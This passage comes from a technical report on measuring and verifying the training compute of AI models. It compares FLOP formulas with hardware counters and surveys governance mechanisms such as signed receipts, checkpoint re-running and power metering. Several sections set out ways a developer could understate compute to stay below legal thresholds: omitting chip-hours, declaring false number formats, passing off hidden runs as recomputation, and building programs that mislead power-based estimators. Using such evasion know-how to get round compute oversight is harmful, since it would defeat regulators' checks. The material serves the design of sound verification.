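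These shares also measure spending, not FLOPs. Epoch AI points out that research tends to use chips less efficiently than a final run, because of debugging, failed jobs and waiting between experiments. If OpenAI's other work achieved half the utilization of its final runs at the same price per GPU-hour, the ratio in FLOPs would be 5.7 instead of 10.4. The shares are also uncertain because Epoch AI had to assume chip prices and utilization, and because the training compute of MiniMax's video models is hard to estimate. Without those models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%.

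The example model, including its final long-sequence stage, takes 1.006 × 10^25 FLOPs. OpenAI's ratio would imply a project total of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOPs if the other work ran at the same utilization as the model's training, or 5.7 × 10^25 if it ran at half that utilization. Both totals are rough, because the ratio covers a company's whole research programme for a year and many of the experiments serve more than one model.

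## Reconciling the two totals

A developer with a static total and a runtime count for the same run should be able to explain nearly all of the difference between them. The order of the steps matters because a mistake in an early step can look like a fault in a later one. The developer defines the scope, aligns the time windows and the chips, converts the number formats, computes both totals, lists the known differences with their sizes, and only then investigates any remaining difference.

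### Scope, time and chips

For the comparison, both totals should cover everything the chips did for the model, including crashed jobs and evaluations, with each job labelled by purpose. The developer can then subtract whatever a particular rule excludes. Starting from the narrower legal scope is harder, because the counters don't record which operations belonged to an evaluation or a repeated step.

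Published utilization figures often cover different time windows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady running, but the 13.7% and 7.7% it gives for later stages, with contexts of 32,000 and 512,000 tokens, are medians. Multiplying a median by the length of a run doesn't give a total. If a job runs at 20% for three fifths of its time and at 5% for the rest, the median is 20% and the mean is 14%, so the median overstates the work by 43%. *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides the FLOPs in a TPU trace by only the time the chips spent executing the operations that carry those FLOPs, so its rate is too high for any period that includes idle gaps.

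Utilization can also change abruptly. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model on 256 H100s whose code included a forgotten debugging setting. This added a slow check on the host CPUs every time the GPUs exchanged data, leaving the tensor cores idle. Removing the setting raised OFU by a factor of 2.5. Applying the later reading to the earlier period would overstate that period's FLOPs by the same factor.

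When the number of chips changes, the European Commission recommends calculating each period separately and adding the results. For a mixture of chip types, it suggests averaging their peak rates, weighted by the number of chips of each type, but this method is less reliable. If 5,000 H100s run at 40% utilization and 5,000 GB200s at 20%, all in BF16, multiplying the average peak by the average utilization overstates the work by 17%. Calculating a separate total for each chip type avoids this error.

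The static total can also be wrong if it multiplies one group of chips' count by the number of groups, because groups that work on different data may receive sequences of different lengths. NVIDIA's *bridge.training.utils.flop_utils*, the documentation of a FLOP counter for training runs, describes adding up the actual lengths across the groups. It leaves out chips that share the same sequences, which would otherwise be counted twice. Reading the lengths for an exact count can slow training, as an earlier method did by about 7%.

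### Number formats

Converting OFU into FLOPs requires the peak rate for the right format, and a wrong peak can also distort a reported MFU. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.utils.flops_utils*, another FLOP-counting module, calculates MFU by dividing by the H100's FP8 peak unless the developer supplies a different one. Because that peak is twice the BF16 peak, a BF16 run with a true MFU of 25% would show 12.5%. Multiplying that figure by the BF16 peak would give half the correct total.

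*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that when a GPU runs work in several formats at once, estimates use the peak throughput of the smallest format, so that any error makes the total too high. This gives a sensible upper bound for screening but is too crude for a reconciliation. If an H100 does 95% of its operations in BF16 and 5% in FP8, the rule nearly doubles the total, which would obscure every other difference between the two methods.

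### Two independent totals

The two totals must come from separate evidence. Erben and colleagues define the utilization in the hardware-based formula as MFU, and they describe the hardware-based estimate as a natural ceiling because it captures all computation. An MFU from the training framework can't provide that ceiling because it excludes recomputation, and using it also makes the calculation circular.

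Suppose the example model trains on 10,000 H100s for 46 days in BF16. The framework calculates an MFU of 22.9% by dividing the 9.0 × 10^24 FLOPs from 6ND by the FLOPs the chips could have performed at their peak rate in that time. Multiplying that MFU by the number of chips, the time and the peak rate per chip gives 9.0 × 10^24 again, regardless of how many operations the chips actually performed.

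A runtime count needs OFU or a profile instead. If OFU averages 35% over the same 46 days, the chips performed 1.38 × 10^25 FLOPs. Chip-hours alone wouldn't be enough because layers with equal FLOPs can take different times on the same GPU, which *FLOPs vs Real Work* (Barba Roque and Cruz, 2026) confirmed for image models.

### The ledger

The developer then lists the known differences, starting from the model FLOPs. The factors below are illustrative.

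| Line | Factor | Running total | Evidence for the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model FLOPs (6ND) | – | 9.0 × 10^24 | Parameter and token counts |
| Full activation recomputation | 4/3 | 1.20 × 10^25 | Training settings and compiled program |
| Tile padding | 1.03 | 1.24 × 10^25 | Kernel names or a short profile |
| Repeated steps | 1.04 | 1.29 × 10^25 | Step entries in the logs of every job |

The factors multiply because the chips also pad the recomputed products, and a repeated step repeats everything in it. Adding the percentages would give an increase of 40% instead of 43%.

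The model FLOPs are below the European threshold of 10^25 and the hardware FLOPs are above it. The Commission lets the developer exclude recomputation, but its guidelines don't mention padding or repeated steps. With both of those included, the total is still only 9.6 × 10^24, so this run exceeds the threshold only if recomputation is counted. Under the rule that Casper and colleagues propose, the developer would report the full 1.29 × 10^25. The ledger could also form part of the itemized report they want.

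Averaging the two totals would only hide the difference between them. Erben and colleagues suggest a geometric mean in their main text and a harmonic mean in an annex, which for this run are 1.08 × 10^25 and 1.06 × 10^25 respectively. Both are over the threshold, but neither is a count of model FLOPs or of hardware FLOPs.

Some architectures need extra lines in the reconciliation. DeepSeek-V4.1, for instance, has a component that chooses which earlier tokens attention should use. NVIDIA's implementation scores every position and then masks the disallowed ones. NVIDIA's formula leaves out the masked scores because the training mathematics doesn't require them, but the chips still calculate them.

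### Investigating the remainder

The ledger total is 1.29 × 10^25 FLOPs, while the counters record 1.38 × 10^25, a gap of 7%. In this case, most of the gap comes from attention, which 6ND omits. If the model trains on sequences of 8,192 tokens, causal attention adds 6.7% to the model FLOPs, raising them to 9.6 × 10^24. Applying the same factors to this figure reduces the gap to less than 1%.

The correction also makes the legal question harder. Excluding recomputation but including padding and repeated steps, the total rises from 9.6 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25 operations. Whether this run exceeds the European threshold now depends on whether padding and repeated steps count, which the guidelines don't address.

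When the gap is larger, its size often suggests the cause:

| Runtime count ÷ static total | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | BF16 peak applied to FP8 work | Profile a few steps by format |
| About 0.92 | H100 clock readings divided by 1,980 MHz | Recalculate with 1,830 MHz |
| About 1.33 | Recomputation missing from the formula | Check the training settings |
| 2 | Fused multiply-adds counted once, or FP8 peak applied to BF16 work | Count one matrix product of known size by both methods |
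| Roughly the number of chips or layers | Static count covers one chip, or one pass through a loop | Compile a small model at two sizes |

A runtime count lower than the formula's estimate is especially suspicious. A chip usually can't train a model with fewer operations than the mathematics requires, so either the runtime count omits some operations or the formula includes too many. One harmless cause is that the formula includes the masked half of attention but the kernel skips it.

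The developer should also test the formula on a model whose operation count is already known. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a report on building training software with AI, recalculated the operation counts instead of relying on the software's own figures. Before calculating utilization on Huawei's Ascend chips, it tested its formula on a model with 500 million parameters, and the result exactly matched an earlier figure of 3.207 billion FLOPs per token. The match is good evidence that nobody had mistyped the formula, but the earlier figure came from the same accounting method, so the test would not have revealed an omission common to both.

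Published parameter counts offer a more independent test. Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model, stores the number of experts per token under a slightly different name from the one NVIDIA's general formula reads. The formula therefore treated it as a 93-layer dense model and gave well under half of its real FLOPs. The new formula implies 104.0 billion active parameters, within 0.2% of the developer's published figure. This test wouldn't detect an error in the attention term, though, because the core of attention has no parameters.

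An undercount like this is easy to miss because the developer expects the runtime count to be higher than the static total and may attribute the whole gap to recomputation.

### The comparison on 608 production jobs

Pedersen and colleagues compared MFU and OFU for 608 training jobs that one of Nvidia's research groups ran on H100s between 27 August and 10 September 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs and came from 26 users. They calculated MFU from the FLOP formula in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training framework, and the running time of the training loop, and OFU from counter readings taken every 30 seconds over the same period. When the chips, the period and the peak are the same, the ratio of MFU to OFU equals the ratio of the two totals.

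The correlation over all jobs was only 0.53, where 1 means the two figures rise together in a straight line. The mean absolute error was 6.2 percentage points. Because the average MFU was 25.1%, an error of that size would change a typical job's total by about a quarter. In 6.7% of jobs, the two figures differed by more than 20 percentage points.

Agreement was generally closer in the largest jobs. Combining the paper's size groups gives:

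| GPUs | Jobs | Mean MFU | Mean absolute error, points | Error relative to mean MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–128 | 154 | 24.1% | 6.2 | 26% |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 | 45% |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 | 45% |
| 512–736 | 155 | 23.9% | 3.6 | 15% |
| 768–5,888 | 158 | 23.5% | 2.4 | 10% |

The number of GPUs may not explain the differences in error. Jobs on 64 GPUs had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 4.1 points for jobs on 1,024. The nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs had almost identical MFUs, so they were probably the same model started nine times. The error probably depends most on whether the formula fits the model, and all 608 jobs came from 80 configurations, so the comparison includes far fewer independent tests than the number of jobs suggests.

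Pedersen and colleagues found errors in the FLOP formula that affected 82 jobs. Without those jobs, the correlation rose to 0.78, and the share of jobs with an error above 10 points fell from 21.8% to 16.7%. They conclude that large gaps consistently came from wrong formulas. That is true of the cases they investigated, but it doesn't explain the roughly 88 remaining jobs with large errors. The 48 jobs on 16 GPUs, for example, had an average error of 12.2 points with a spread of only 2.0, which suggests a systematic cause that nobody has identified. One possible cause is the number format. The researchers divided every job's FLOP rate by the BF16 peak, so a job that used FP8 could show an MFU up to twice its OFU even if its formula was correct.

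### Two errors in Megatron-LM

One of the formula errors explains the gap in the 288-GPU job mentioned earlier, which had a reported MFU of 54.27% but an OFU of 25.58%. The job trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters that compresses each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts. Megatron-LM's formula calculated the experts' arithmetic using all 2,048 numbers, so it overstated that arithmetic about fourfold and made the job look like one of the most efficient on the cluster.

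After the researchers corrected the formula, the MFU fell to 18.45%. Over one day, the reported MFU corresponds to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the corrected MFU to 4.5 × 10^21, and the on-chip count to 6.3 × 10^21.

The correction reversed the gap, leaving the hardware count 39% higher than the corrected model FLOPs. Pedersen and colleagues don't explain the remaining difference or report whether the job used recomputation. If it used full recomputation, that and 4% of tile padding would together add almost exactly 39%. This is only a guess, and a second mistake in the formula could leave a gap of the same size. Deciding between these explanations would require checking the job's settings or profiling a few steps.

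The other error affected hybrid models with 8 billion parameters, which alternate between attention layers, Mamba layers (which process a sequence without comparing every pair of tokens), ordinary feed-forward layers and mixture-of-experts layers. The version of Megatron-LM that these jobs used had no formula for this mixture and counted every layer as attention plus a full feed-forward block. It reported an MFU of 24.51%, while the OFU was 15.56%.

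Developers then gave each type of layer its own formula. Later runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs had MFUs of 17.8–18.0% and OFUs of 18.5–18.7%. OFU, the hardware figure, was now about 4% higher than MFU, which is close to what tile padding usually adds. This fix is more convincing than the one for the 288-GPU job because it leaves almost none of the gap unexplained, but the test was less direct because the researchers compared new runs instead of recalculating the old ones.

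The world model described earlier, whose formula omitted recomputation, is a third case in which the counters showed that a static figure was wrong. In all three cases, the counters did not show why, so people had to read the formula to find the error.

### The 6,144-GPU run

The 711-hour comparison covered 174 jobs from one pre-training run on 6,144 GB200s. The model was a mixture-of-experts hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, trained in mixed number formats. The correlation between MFU and OFU was 0.718 across individual moments and 0.977 across job averages. Clock readings and brief changes in the workload add noise to single readings, and averaging over hours removes most of it, so a reconciliation should use whole jobs.

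The run also tested the conversion between number formats. During several debugging periods, the developers switched to BF16 alone. Each GPU performed about as many FLOPs per second as before, but BF16 has a lower peak, so that speed was a larger fraction of the peak. MFU and OFU both rose, and stayed within one percentage point of each other on average in both modes.

That agreement is better evidence that a total is accurate than the correlation of 0.977, which would have been the same if the formula had overstated every job's compute by 50%.

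### How close the totals should be

A remaining gap of up to about 5% seems acceptable for a large, steady run whose formula has passed a test on a known model. The corrected hybrid runs came that close without any allowance for padding. A gap above 10% needs an explanation, since 10% was the average gap for jobs on 768 or more GPUs before adjusting for recomputation or padding. The evidence doesn't support a fixed tolerance for small jobs or new architectures.

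When a run is near a threshold, the tolerance has to be smaller than the run's distance from it. At 9.0 × 10^24 model FLOPs, the example run would need another 11% to reach 10^25. With attention included, it would need only 4%, so an unexplained 5% difference could determine whether the run counts as reaching the threshold.

Outsiders' estimates are rarely this close. Erben and colleagues report that hardware-based and parameter-based totals differed by an average factor of 1.4 for 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. Epoch AI labels an entry in its database "Confident" if the true value is probably within a factor of three.

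Agreement in average utilization is much weaker evidence than agreement between complete totals. Across the 608 jobs, the average MFU was 25.1% and the average OFU was 25.0%, even though the two figures differed by 6.2 points in a typical job. Overestimates in some jobs offset underestimates in others. Correct MFUs should have averaged somewhat less than OFU, because OFU also includes padding and recomputation.

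Those averages also weight every job equally, whereas a total depends on how many chips each job used and for how long. Suppose a job on 5,888 GPUs has an MFU of 10% and an OFU of 15%, and an equally long job on 16 GPUs has an MFU of 35% and an OFU of 30%. Both measures average 22.5%, but the runtime total is 49% higher than the static total.

Errors can also cancel within a single job. If the example model trained on sequences of about 61,000 tokens, forgetting the causal mask would add a third to its static total. Full recomputation adds about a third to the hardware count. A formula that ignored both would match the counters almost exactly but still overstate the model FLOPs by a third.

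Even a correct utilization figure doesn't show how many chips were used for the model or for how long. If a developer leaves a fifth of the chip-hours out of both calculations, by oversight or on purpose, MFU and OFU can agree exactly while both totals are about 20% too low. Erben and colleagues would let developers with 100,000 GPUs submit averages instead of a log for every GPU, because failures at that scale make individual logs unwieldy. Averages are reasonable for reporting utilization, but to find missing chip-hours, a checker needs to compare a list of the chips and the hours each one ran with the cluster's job records.

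## Judging which total is harder to falsify

Reconciling the two totals can reveal mistakes, but a developer can still make them agree by deliberately leaving chips out of both, without altering a formula or a counter.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (April 2026) reviewed regulations in the EU, the United States and the UK and found that they relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. None of the three had an independent technical way to check the figures. Anyone checking a total without such a method needs to know who supplied each number in it and what that party would gain by changing it.

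### Who controls each input

A developer whose total is near a legal threshold usually gains from a low one. In the table, "operator" means whoever runs the chips, which may be the developer or a cloud provider.

| Input | Who controls it | Effect of a false value | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Developer | Static total changes in proportion | The weights themselves |
| Training tokens | Developer | Static total changes in proportion | Re-running parts of the training from saved checkpoints |
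| Graph or compiled program | Developer | A smaller program than the real one lowers the static total | Recompiling the source and checking that it reproduces the results |
| Operator formulas | Framework's maintainers, or the developer for custom kernels | A missing formula counts as zero; a wrong one can err either way | Counting one operation of known size |
| Step log | Developer | Missing steps lower the static total | Chip-hours that the log doesn't explain |
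| Number format | Developer | Naming a slower format than the real one lowers the runtime total | A short profile by format |
| Counter reading | Chipmaker designs the counter; operator keeps the readings | Missing or reduced readings lower the runtime total | A power meter outside the server |
| Driver and monitoring software | Chipmaker writes them; operator installs them | Runtime total can move either way | Signed software, or a reading by another route |
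| Firmware | Chipmaker | Runtime total can move either way, on every chip of that type | Independent review of the chip; tests on known work |
| List of chips and hours | Operator | Omissions lower both totals | Sales records, bills and inspections |

The developer supplies nearly everything in a static estimate, and one false number, such as the token count, is enough.

A runtime count contains far more numbers than a compiler or formula estimate, but the extra detail protects against falsification less than it might seem, because whoever holds the files can alter all the numbers in the same way. A second copy held by someone else is better protection than any amount of detail. Testing a counter on known work has a similar weakness, because it shows only that the counter was right during the test.

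The reported number format deserves particular suspicion because a developer could report genuine utilization readings with a false format, which could make the total wrong by a factor of two on an H100 or up to eight on a GB200.

A total is harder for a developer to falsify if it rents the chips, because it doesn't control the provider's billing records, which show the type of chip and the chip-hours. Ansari rates such records as usable today. But one provider's records miss runs in the developer's own data center and show only part of a run spread over several providers.

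### What each method can establish

Anyone with the true program can recompute a static estimate, so a checker doesn't have to trust the developer's arithmetic. But the estimate doesn't show that the chips ran that program, or that they ran nothing else. A runtime count includes all the work the chips did, declared or not, but doesn't show which model it was for.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer that reports using 80% of its data center's compute for inference (running finished models for users) and 20% for training, when the whole facility is working on one training run. Even if the runtime count for the building were exactly right, the reported training total would be one-fifth of the true figure. A developer could also present one long run as several unrelated shorter ones.

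*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier has to confirm that the declared work is accurate, that known data centers did no large undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. A static estimate helps check the declared work once somebody has confirmed that the program ran. A runtime count helps find undeclared work on known chips. Neither helps with chips that nobody has listed. Baker and colleagues also point out that a rational cheater will target the weakest part of the verification, so a very precise FLOP count adds little if the list of chips is poor.

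### Counters that the owner can reach

Ansari's paper sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working, and compares three designs for metering compute on the chip. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which would allow only a licensed amount of computing. Another puts a separate processor beside the chip in a sealed enclosure. The third and cheapest repurposes the performance counters that chips already have, and Ansari considers it the weakest of the three against an adversary. Engineers designed these counters for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner, and software can reach them through firmware interfaces.

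Ansari didn't test this judgment about the design by attacking real chips, but it is hard to disagree with. The counters behind OFU exist to help operators find slow jobs, and operators using them for that have no reason to falsify them. Ansari would use repurposed counters for domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate, and sealed designs for checks between states.

The security blocks would need fewer than 40,000 transistors each, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Time is a bigger obstacle than chip space. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

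A more secure counter also achieves little if its readings are stored in an ordinary file. The chip would have to sign each reading with a private key that the owner can't extract, and run only approved firmware, which a feature called secure boot is meant to ensure. Current chips have versions of both, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these would withstand a determined state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies of this kind. Some hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

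### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that protect a program and its data from the machine's operator. These features can also produce evidence for an auditor. Petrie and Aarne describe systems in which keys built into the processors sign a record of the software that was loaded, and later of the code and data used in training. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures.

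This mainly strengthens the static estimate, because it links a program to a machine. It doesn't stop the developer from running other software on the same chips without recording it. As of April 2025, Nvidia's early-access version covered only a single server, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Nvidia also did not claim that it would resist sophisticated physical tampering.

Counting operations at runtime conflicts with confidential computing, which is supposed to hide a workload from the operator, because activity counters reveal something about the workload. A developer who plans to rely on both should confirm on the actual chip, driver and firmware that tensor activity is still readable in the protected mode. If it isn't, the developer has to choose between a signed record of the program and a continuous count of the operations.

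### Receipts that travel with the results

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to supply the label that runtime counts lack. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", whose design anyone could inspect. Whenever the chip sent out an intermediate result, such as a set of gradients, the guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt for the FLOPs that went into it. A verifier could follow the receipts back to the random numbers from which training started to get the total for a finished model. The system could also report only that the total was below some limit, to keep the exact figure secret.

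Petrie and Aarne work out the bookkeeping for many chips:

1. Each chip switches off and on again, which clears its memory. Its guarantee processor creates a new session number with a count of zero.
2. As the chip works, the processor keeps a running count of its FLOPs.
3. Any data the chip sends to another chip carries a log of every session that could have influenced it, with the count for each.
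4. The receiving processor merges that log into its own. If both contain the same session, it keeps the higher count.

A single running total could count the same operations twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 FLOPs and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip added that total to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. A log with a separate entry for each chip would contain 2,000 and 1,000, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. Each entry is small, so a log for a million chips takes up only about 30 megabytes.

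The scheme would solve the attribution problem better than anything else in the literature covered here, but it would not make the underlying count more accurate. Petrie and Aarne assume that the guarantee processor already has a good FLOP count for its own chip, from performance counters, from the kernels or from power readings. Any errors in those sources carry over into the receipts. If the count is based on the wrong number format, every receipt is wrong by the same factor.

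The receipts' scope also doesn't match any of the legal rules. The receipts include everything a chip did in its session that could have affected the result, so unrelated earlier work might count. They can miss work on outputs that a chip never sends, such as the failed attempts at synthetic reasoning traces that Petrie and Aarne mention. The European Commission's rule generally counts those attempts if the data are private. The receipts might also leave out steps lost in a crash. If every chip restarts with a new session and loads a checkpoint, the log that comes with the checkpoint ends at the point when the developer saved it.

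A developer could also hide compute by training a model elsewhere and feeding in its outputs as if people had written them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect samples of the outside data, or that the system accept only data that is already some months old. Such a delay would slow down a violation but not prevent it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOPs per workload and a delay of three months, a developer chaining runs together would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

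Receipts can't track results once they leave the protected chips. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a system made of several expert networks that hardly communicate. Each chip would handle what looks like a complete small model, and only someone who could see more of the system could tell that the pieces belonged together. Petrie and colleagues would address this partly by setting cautious thresholds and partly by requiring developers to report what each model is for.

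### Checking the declared program as it runs

The same guarantee processor could address the main gap in a static estimate, which is the lack of proof that the program ran. In this version, the developer declares the computation graph, and the processor repeats a random portion of each operation to check whether the answers match. This might take little extra computing power. Petrie and Aarne suggest a processor that can check the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 processor blocks, or about 0.5% of the chip.

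A developer can declare the graph of a dense model in advance, but a mixture-of-experts model's routing depends on the data, so the system would have to record its operations as they happened. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of records per second. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte per second, or about 4 petabytes over a 46-day run, so the chips would have to analyze the records during the run rather than store them all in one place.

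None of this equipment was ready when Ansari reviewed the field. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027 but estimated that designs built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. Separate enclosures added to existing chips would be faster to deploy but probably easier to defeat.

### Comparing declared work with possible work

Compute accounting starts from the chips rather than from the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe adding up the work a data center has declared and a verifier has confirmed, then comparing that total with the work the chips could have done. The data center passes if the difference is too small for a forbidden training run.

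The share of chip-hours an operator can leave unexplained depends on the size of the data center. At 40% utilization in BF16, a run of 10^25 FLOPs takes about 7 million H100-hours. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so the operator has to explain at least 92% of them to rule out such a run. With 100,000 H100s, the operator has to explain at least 99.2%. The method therefore gets harder to apply as data centers grow, unless the threshold grows with them.

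Compute accounting also reverses the incentive to understate. A developer who wants to hide a training run now gains by exaggerating the declared work, because the exaggeration covers the chip-hours used by the hidden run. This helps a checker who requires both kinds of report, since a developer who understates one training run to stay below a threshold must attribute the missing chip-hours to something else.

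Recomputation allows this kind of exaggeration. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer who declares a run of 10^25 FLOPs while the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeat part of the work. Full activation recomputation would normally add only a third, so the increase in their example is high. An inspector who accepts the difference as recomputation can't tell whether the chips used those extra operations for something else.

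Suppose a data center executes 4 × 10^25 FLOPs in a year. The developer declares 3 × 10^25 model FLOPs and says that full recomputation accounts for the rest. If the declared work actually ran without recomputation, the other 10^25 FLOPs could have gone to another model, which is enough to reach the European threshold.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting, and each deals with the slack differently. A verifier can count chip-hours and assume that the declared work ran efficiently:

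$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared model FLOPs}}{\text{peak FLOPs per hour} \times \text{MFU}}.$$

The verifier has to assume a high MFU, because a developer who beats the assumed figure will have chip-hours to spare. But honest developers often fall well short of it. If the verifier assumes 50% and a run achieves 20%, the average on Nvidia's internal clusters, the formula leaves 60% of the run's chip-hours unexplained. Lowering the assumption to avoid false alarms would again leave more efficient developers with spare chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what is achievable in practice, and even helping less efficient developers to reach it.

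The verifier can instead estimate the hardware FLOPs from physical measurements and limit how many of them the developer may attribute to each model FLOP. A limit of one would close the gap, but it would also rule out recomputation during training, which Baker and colleagues expect would substantially reduce efficiency. Inference has no backward pass and normally no recomputation, so the limit would have little effect on its efficiency.

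A verifier's remaining option is to compare the pattern of power use or network traffic over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. It is still unclear whether a developer could fit the declared work into fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern.

For the near term, Scher and Thiergart prefer limiting the connections between chips to counting FLOP. Inspectors would confirm that the chips sit in small groups, of perhaps 128, with very slow connections to the outside. Such a group can still answer users' questions, but it can't exchange gradients quickly enough to take part in a large training run, however much recomputation the operator claims. The limits would also hinder permitted work such as generating video, and they might stop working if developers learn to train over slow connections.

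### Re-running samples of the work

A verifier can test a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer keeps the training code, the data and regular checkpoints. The verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the declared data, and checks whether this leads to the later one. If it does, there is good evidence that the declared program produced the model, so a static estimate for that program is informative about the compute used to train the model.

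Testing a random sample of a transcript's segments can take little compute. If a fifth of the segments are false and a false segment always fails the test, 14 random samples have a 96% chance of including at least one false segment. For a run divided into 1,000 equal segments, testing 14 takes 1.4% of the training compute. If the run used 10^25 FLOPs, the tests would take 1,000 H100s about four days at 40% utilization. If only 1% of the segments are false, the verifier needs about 300 samples for the same confidence, or 30% of the run.

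Random sampling is least likely to catch rare breaks, such as the point where a developer has joined records from two different runs, so Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment. They also want proof that training started from random weights. Otherwise a developer could omit the early part of a run and present a partly trained model as the starting point, which would lower the total without falsifying any of the remaining steps.

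The biggest limitation of re-running as a check on a compute total is that it verifies the results but not how much computation was done. Recomputation doesn't change what the model learns, so a run passes the same test with or without it. Code can also include calculations that have no effect on the result, and a developer might declare them without having performed them. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest to rule out of the ways they discuss to inflate declared compute. Crashed steps and abandoned branches aren't in the transcript.

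Re-running training also has practical difficulties. The same training step can give slightly different numbers on different chips, so the verifier needs similar hardware and a tolerance for random variation. Reinforcement learning generates its data during training, which rules out one of the better defences, a random data order that the developer can't choose. The developer must submit the weights and code, so both sides have to trust the computers that re-run the training. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method is one to five years away. Researchers have tested the defences in only a few experiments.

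### Estimating FLOPs from electricity

Arithmetic takes energy, and a meter on a power cable doesn't depend on the chip's firmware. If P is the power in watts and e the number of operations the chip completes per joule, the total is

$$C = \int P(t)\,e(t)\,dt.$$

The difficulty is in e, which Baker and colleagues say depends on factors including the number format, how often the chip moves data to and from memory, the clock speed, the temperature and the wear on the hardware. The same readings may fit several kinds of work. In a simplified version of their example, one server's readings fit either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, and another server's fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. A developer could run B on the first server and A on the second, for a total of 400 operations, but claim the reverse and declare only 200. The verifier could reject such inefficient combinations,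 but would first have to know what was possible on each machine.

Two small experiments in 2026 give an idea of the accuracy. In the first, a researcher ran 21 training-like programs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, and fitted an estimator to readings of power and memory activity, using counts from PyTorch's FlopCounterMode as the reference. The average error on programs left out of the fitting was 4.5%. But in 59% of the random splits into fitting and test programs, the estimate for at least one test program was off by more than 10%.

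The errors were larger on two linked V100s, even though these are data-center chips with better instruments. With 88 programs, a simple estimator using power, memory activity and the traffic between the chips had a median error of 15.1%. Using power alone reduced the error to 12.9%, and a small neural network had an error of 10.4%.

The researcher then wrote programs designed to mislead the estimator. The most effective approach raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. With an error that large, a run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOPs would appear to be at about the European threshold of 10^25. A regulator who wanted to catch every run above the threshold would have to investigate any run estimated at 5.9 × 10^24 or more.

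A skilled opponent could probably cause larger errors, since the same person built the estimator and attacked it. The power readings came from sensors on the boards, through Nvidia's software, so a real inspector would need separate meters. The programs on the V100s all used 16-bit arithmetic, so the test left out the uncertainty about number formats. However, the work involved only one researcher and two old chips, and larger studies with calibration for each type of workload might narrow the errors considerably.

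Even a crude power estimate has some value as a cross-check, because a developer who falsifies the counters would also have to explain the electricity use. Ansari notes that power is already measured at most large sites and can roughly indicate how much computing is done there. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

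### The European proposals

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose checking whether the hardware-based and parameter-based totals agree, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large compute clusters. The study is external, so it doesn't bind the Commission.

Comparing the two totals is a good way to find mistakes but a poor way to detect dishonesty. In Erben and colleagues' comparison, the totals differed by an average factor of 1.4 with no suggestion of cheating, so if a developer reported a run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOPs as 10^25, the discrepancy would look ordinary. A developer who prepares both totals can also adjust one to match the other.

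Whistleblowers look like a promising way to expose false compute declarations. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees. An engineer who knows that a training run is missing from the log can report it without a hardware counter. Even employees who are unaware of any violation may know facts that contradict the declaration, such as how long a run lasted or how many chips were assigned to it. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they work less well when only a few loyal people know the full details, or when a government controls what employees can say and to whom.

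Monitoring clusters makes it harder to falsify the list of chips, which can't be checked from either total. Of the proposals, monitoring probably adds the most to a runtime count, especially if the same outside party records the number of chips and collects their readings.

### Honest mistakes

The owner's access to the counters hardly matters when the developer wants an accurate total. In that case, the runtime count protects better against error because it includes code that a formula left out and work that nobody remembered to log. The developer still needs a static total to separate out recomputation and apply a legal rule.

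### A developer who understates

A developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold controls its own logs, but usually not the chip's design or firmware. Which total is harder to falsify then depends on who collects the chip's readings. If a cloud provider collects them, the runtime count is harder to falsify than a static estimate, because the developer would need the provider's help. If the developer collects them, the runtime count is only self-reported, and a static estimate is the better basis for an investigation, provided that the regulator can recompute it from the program and test samples of the run.

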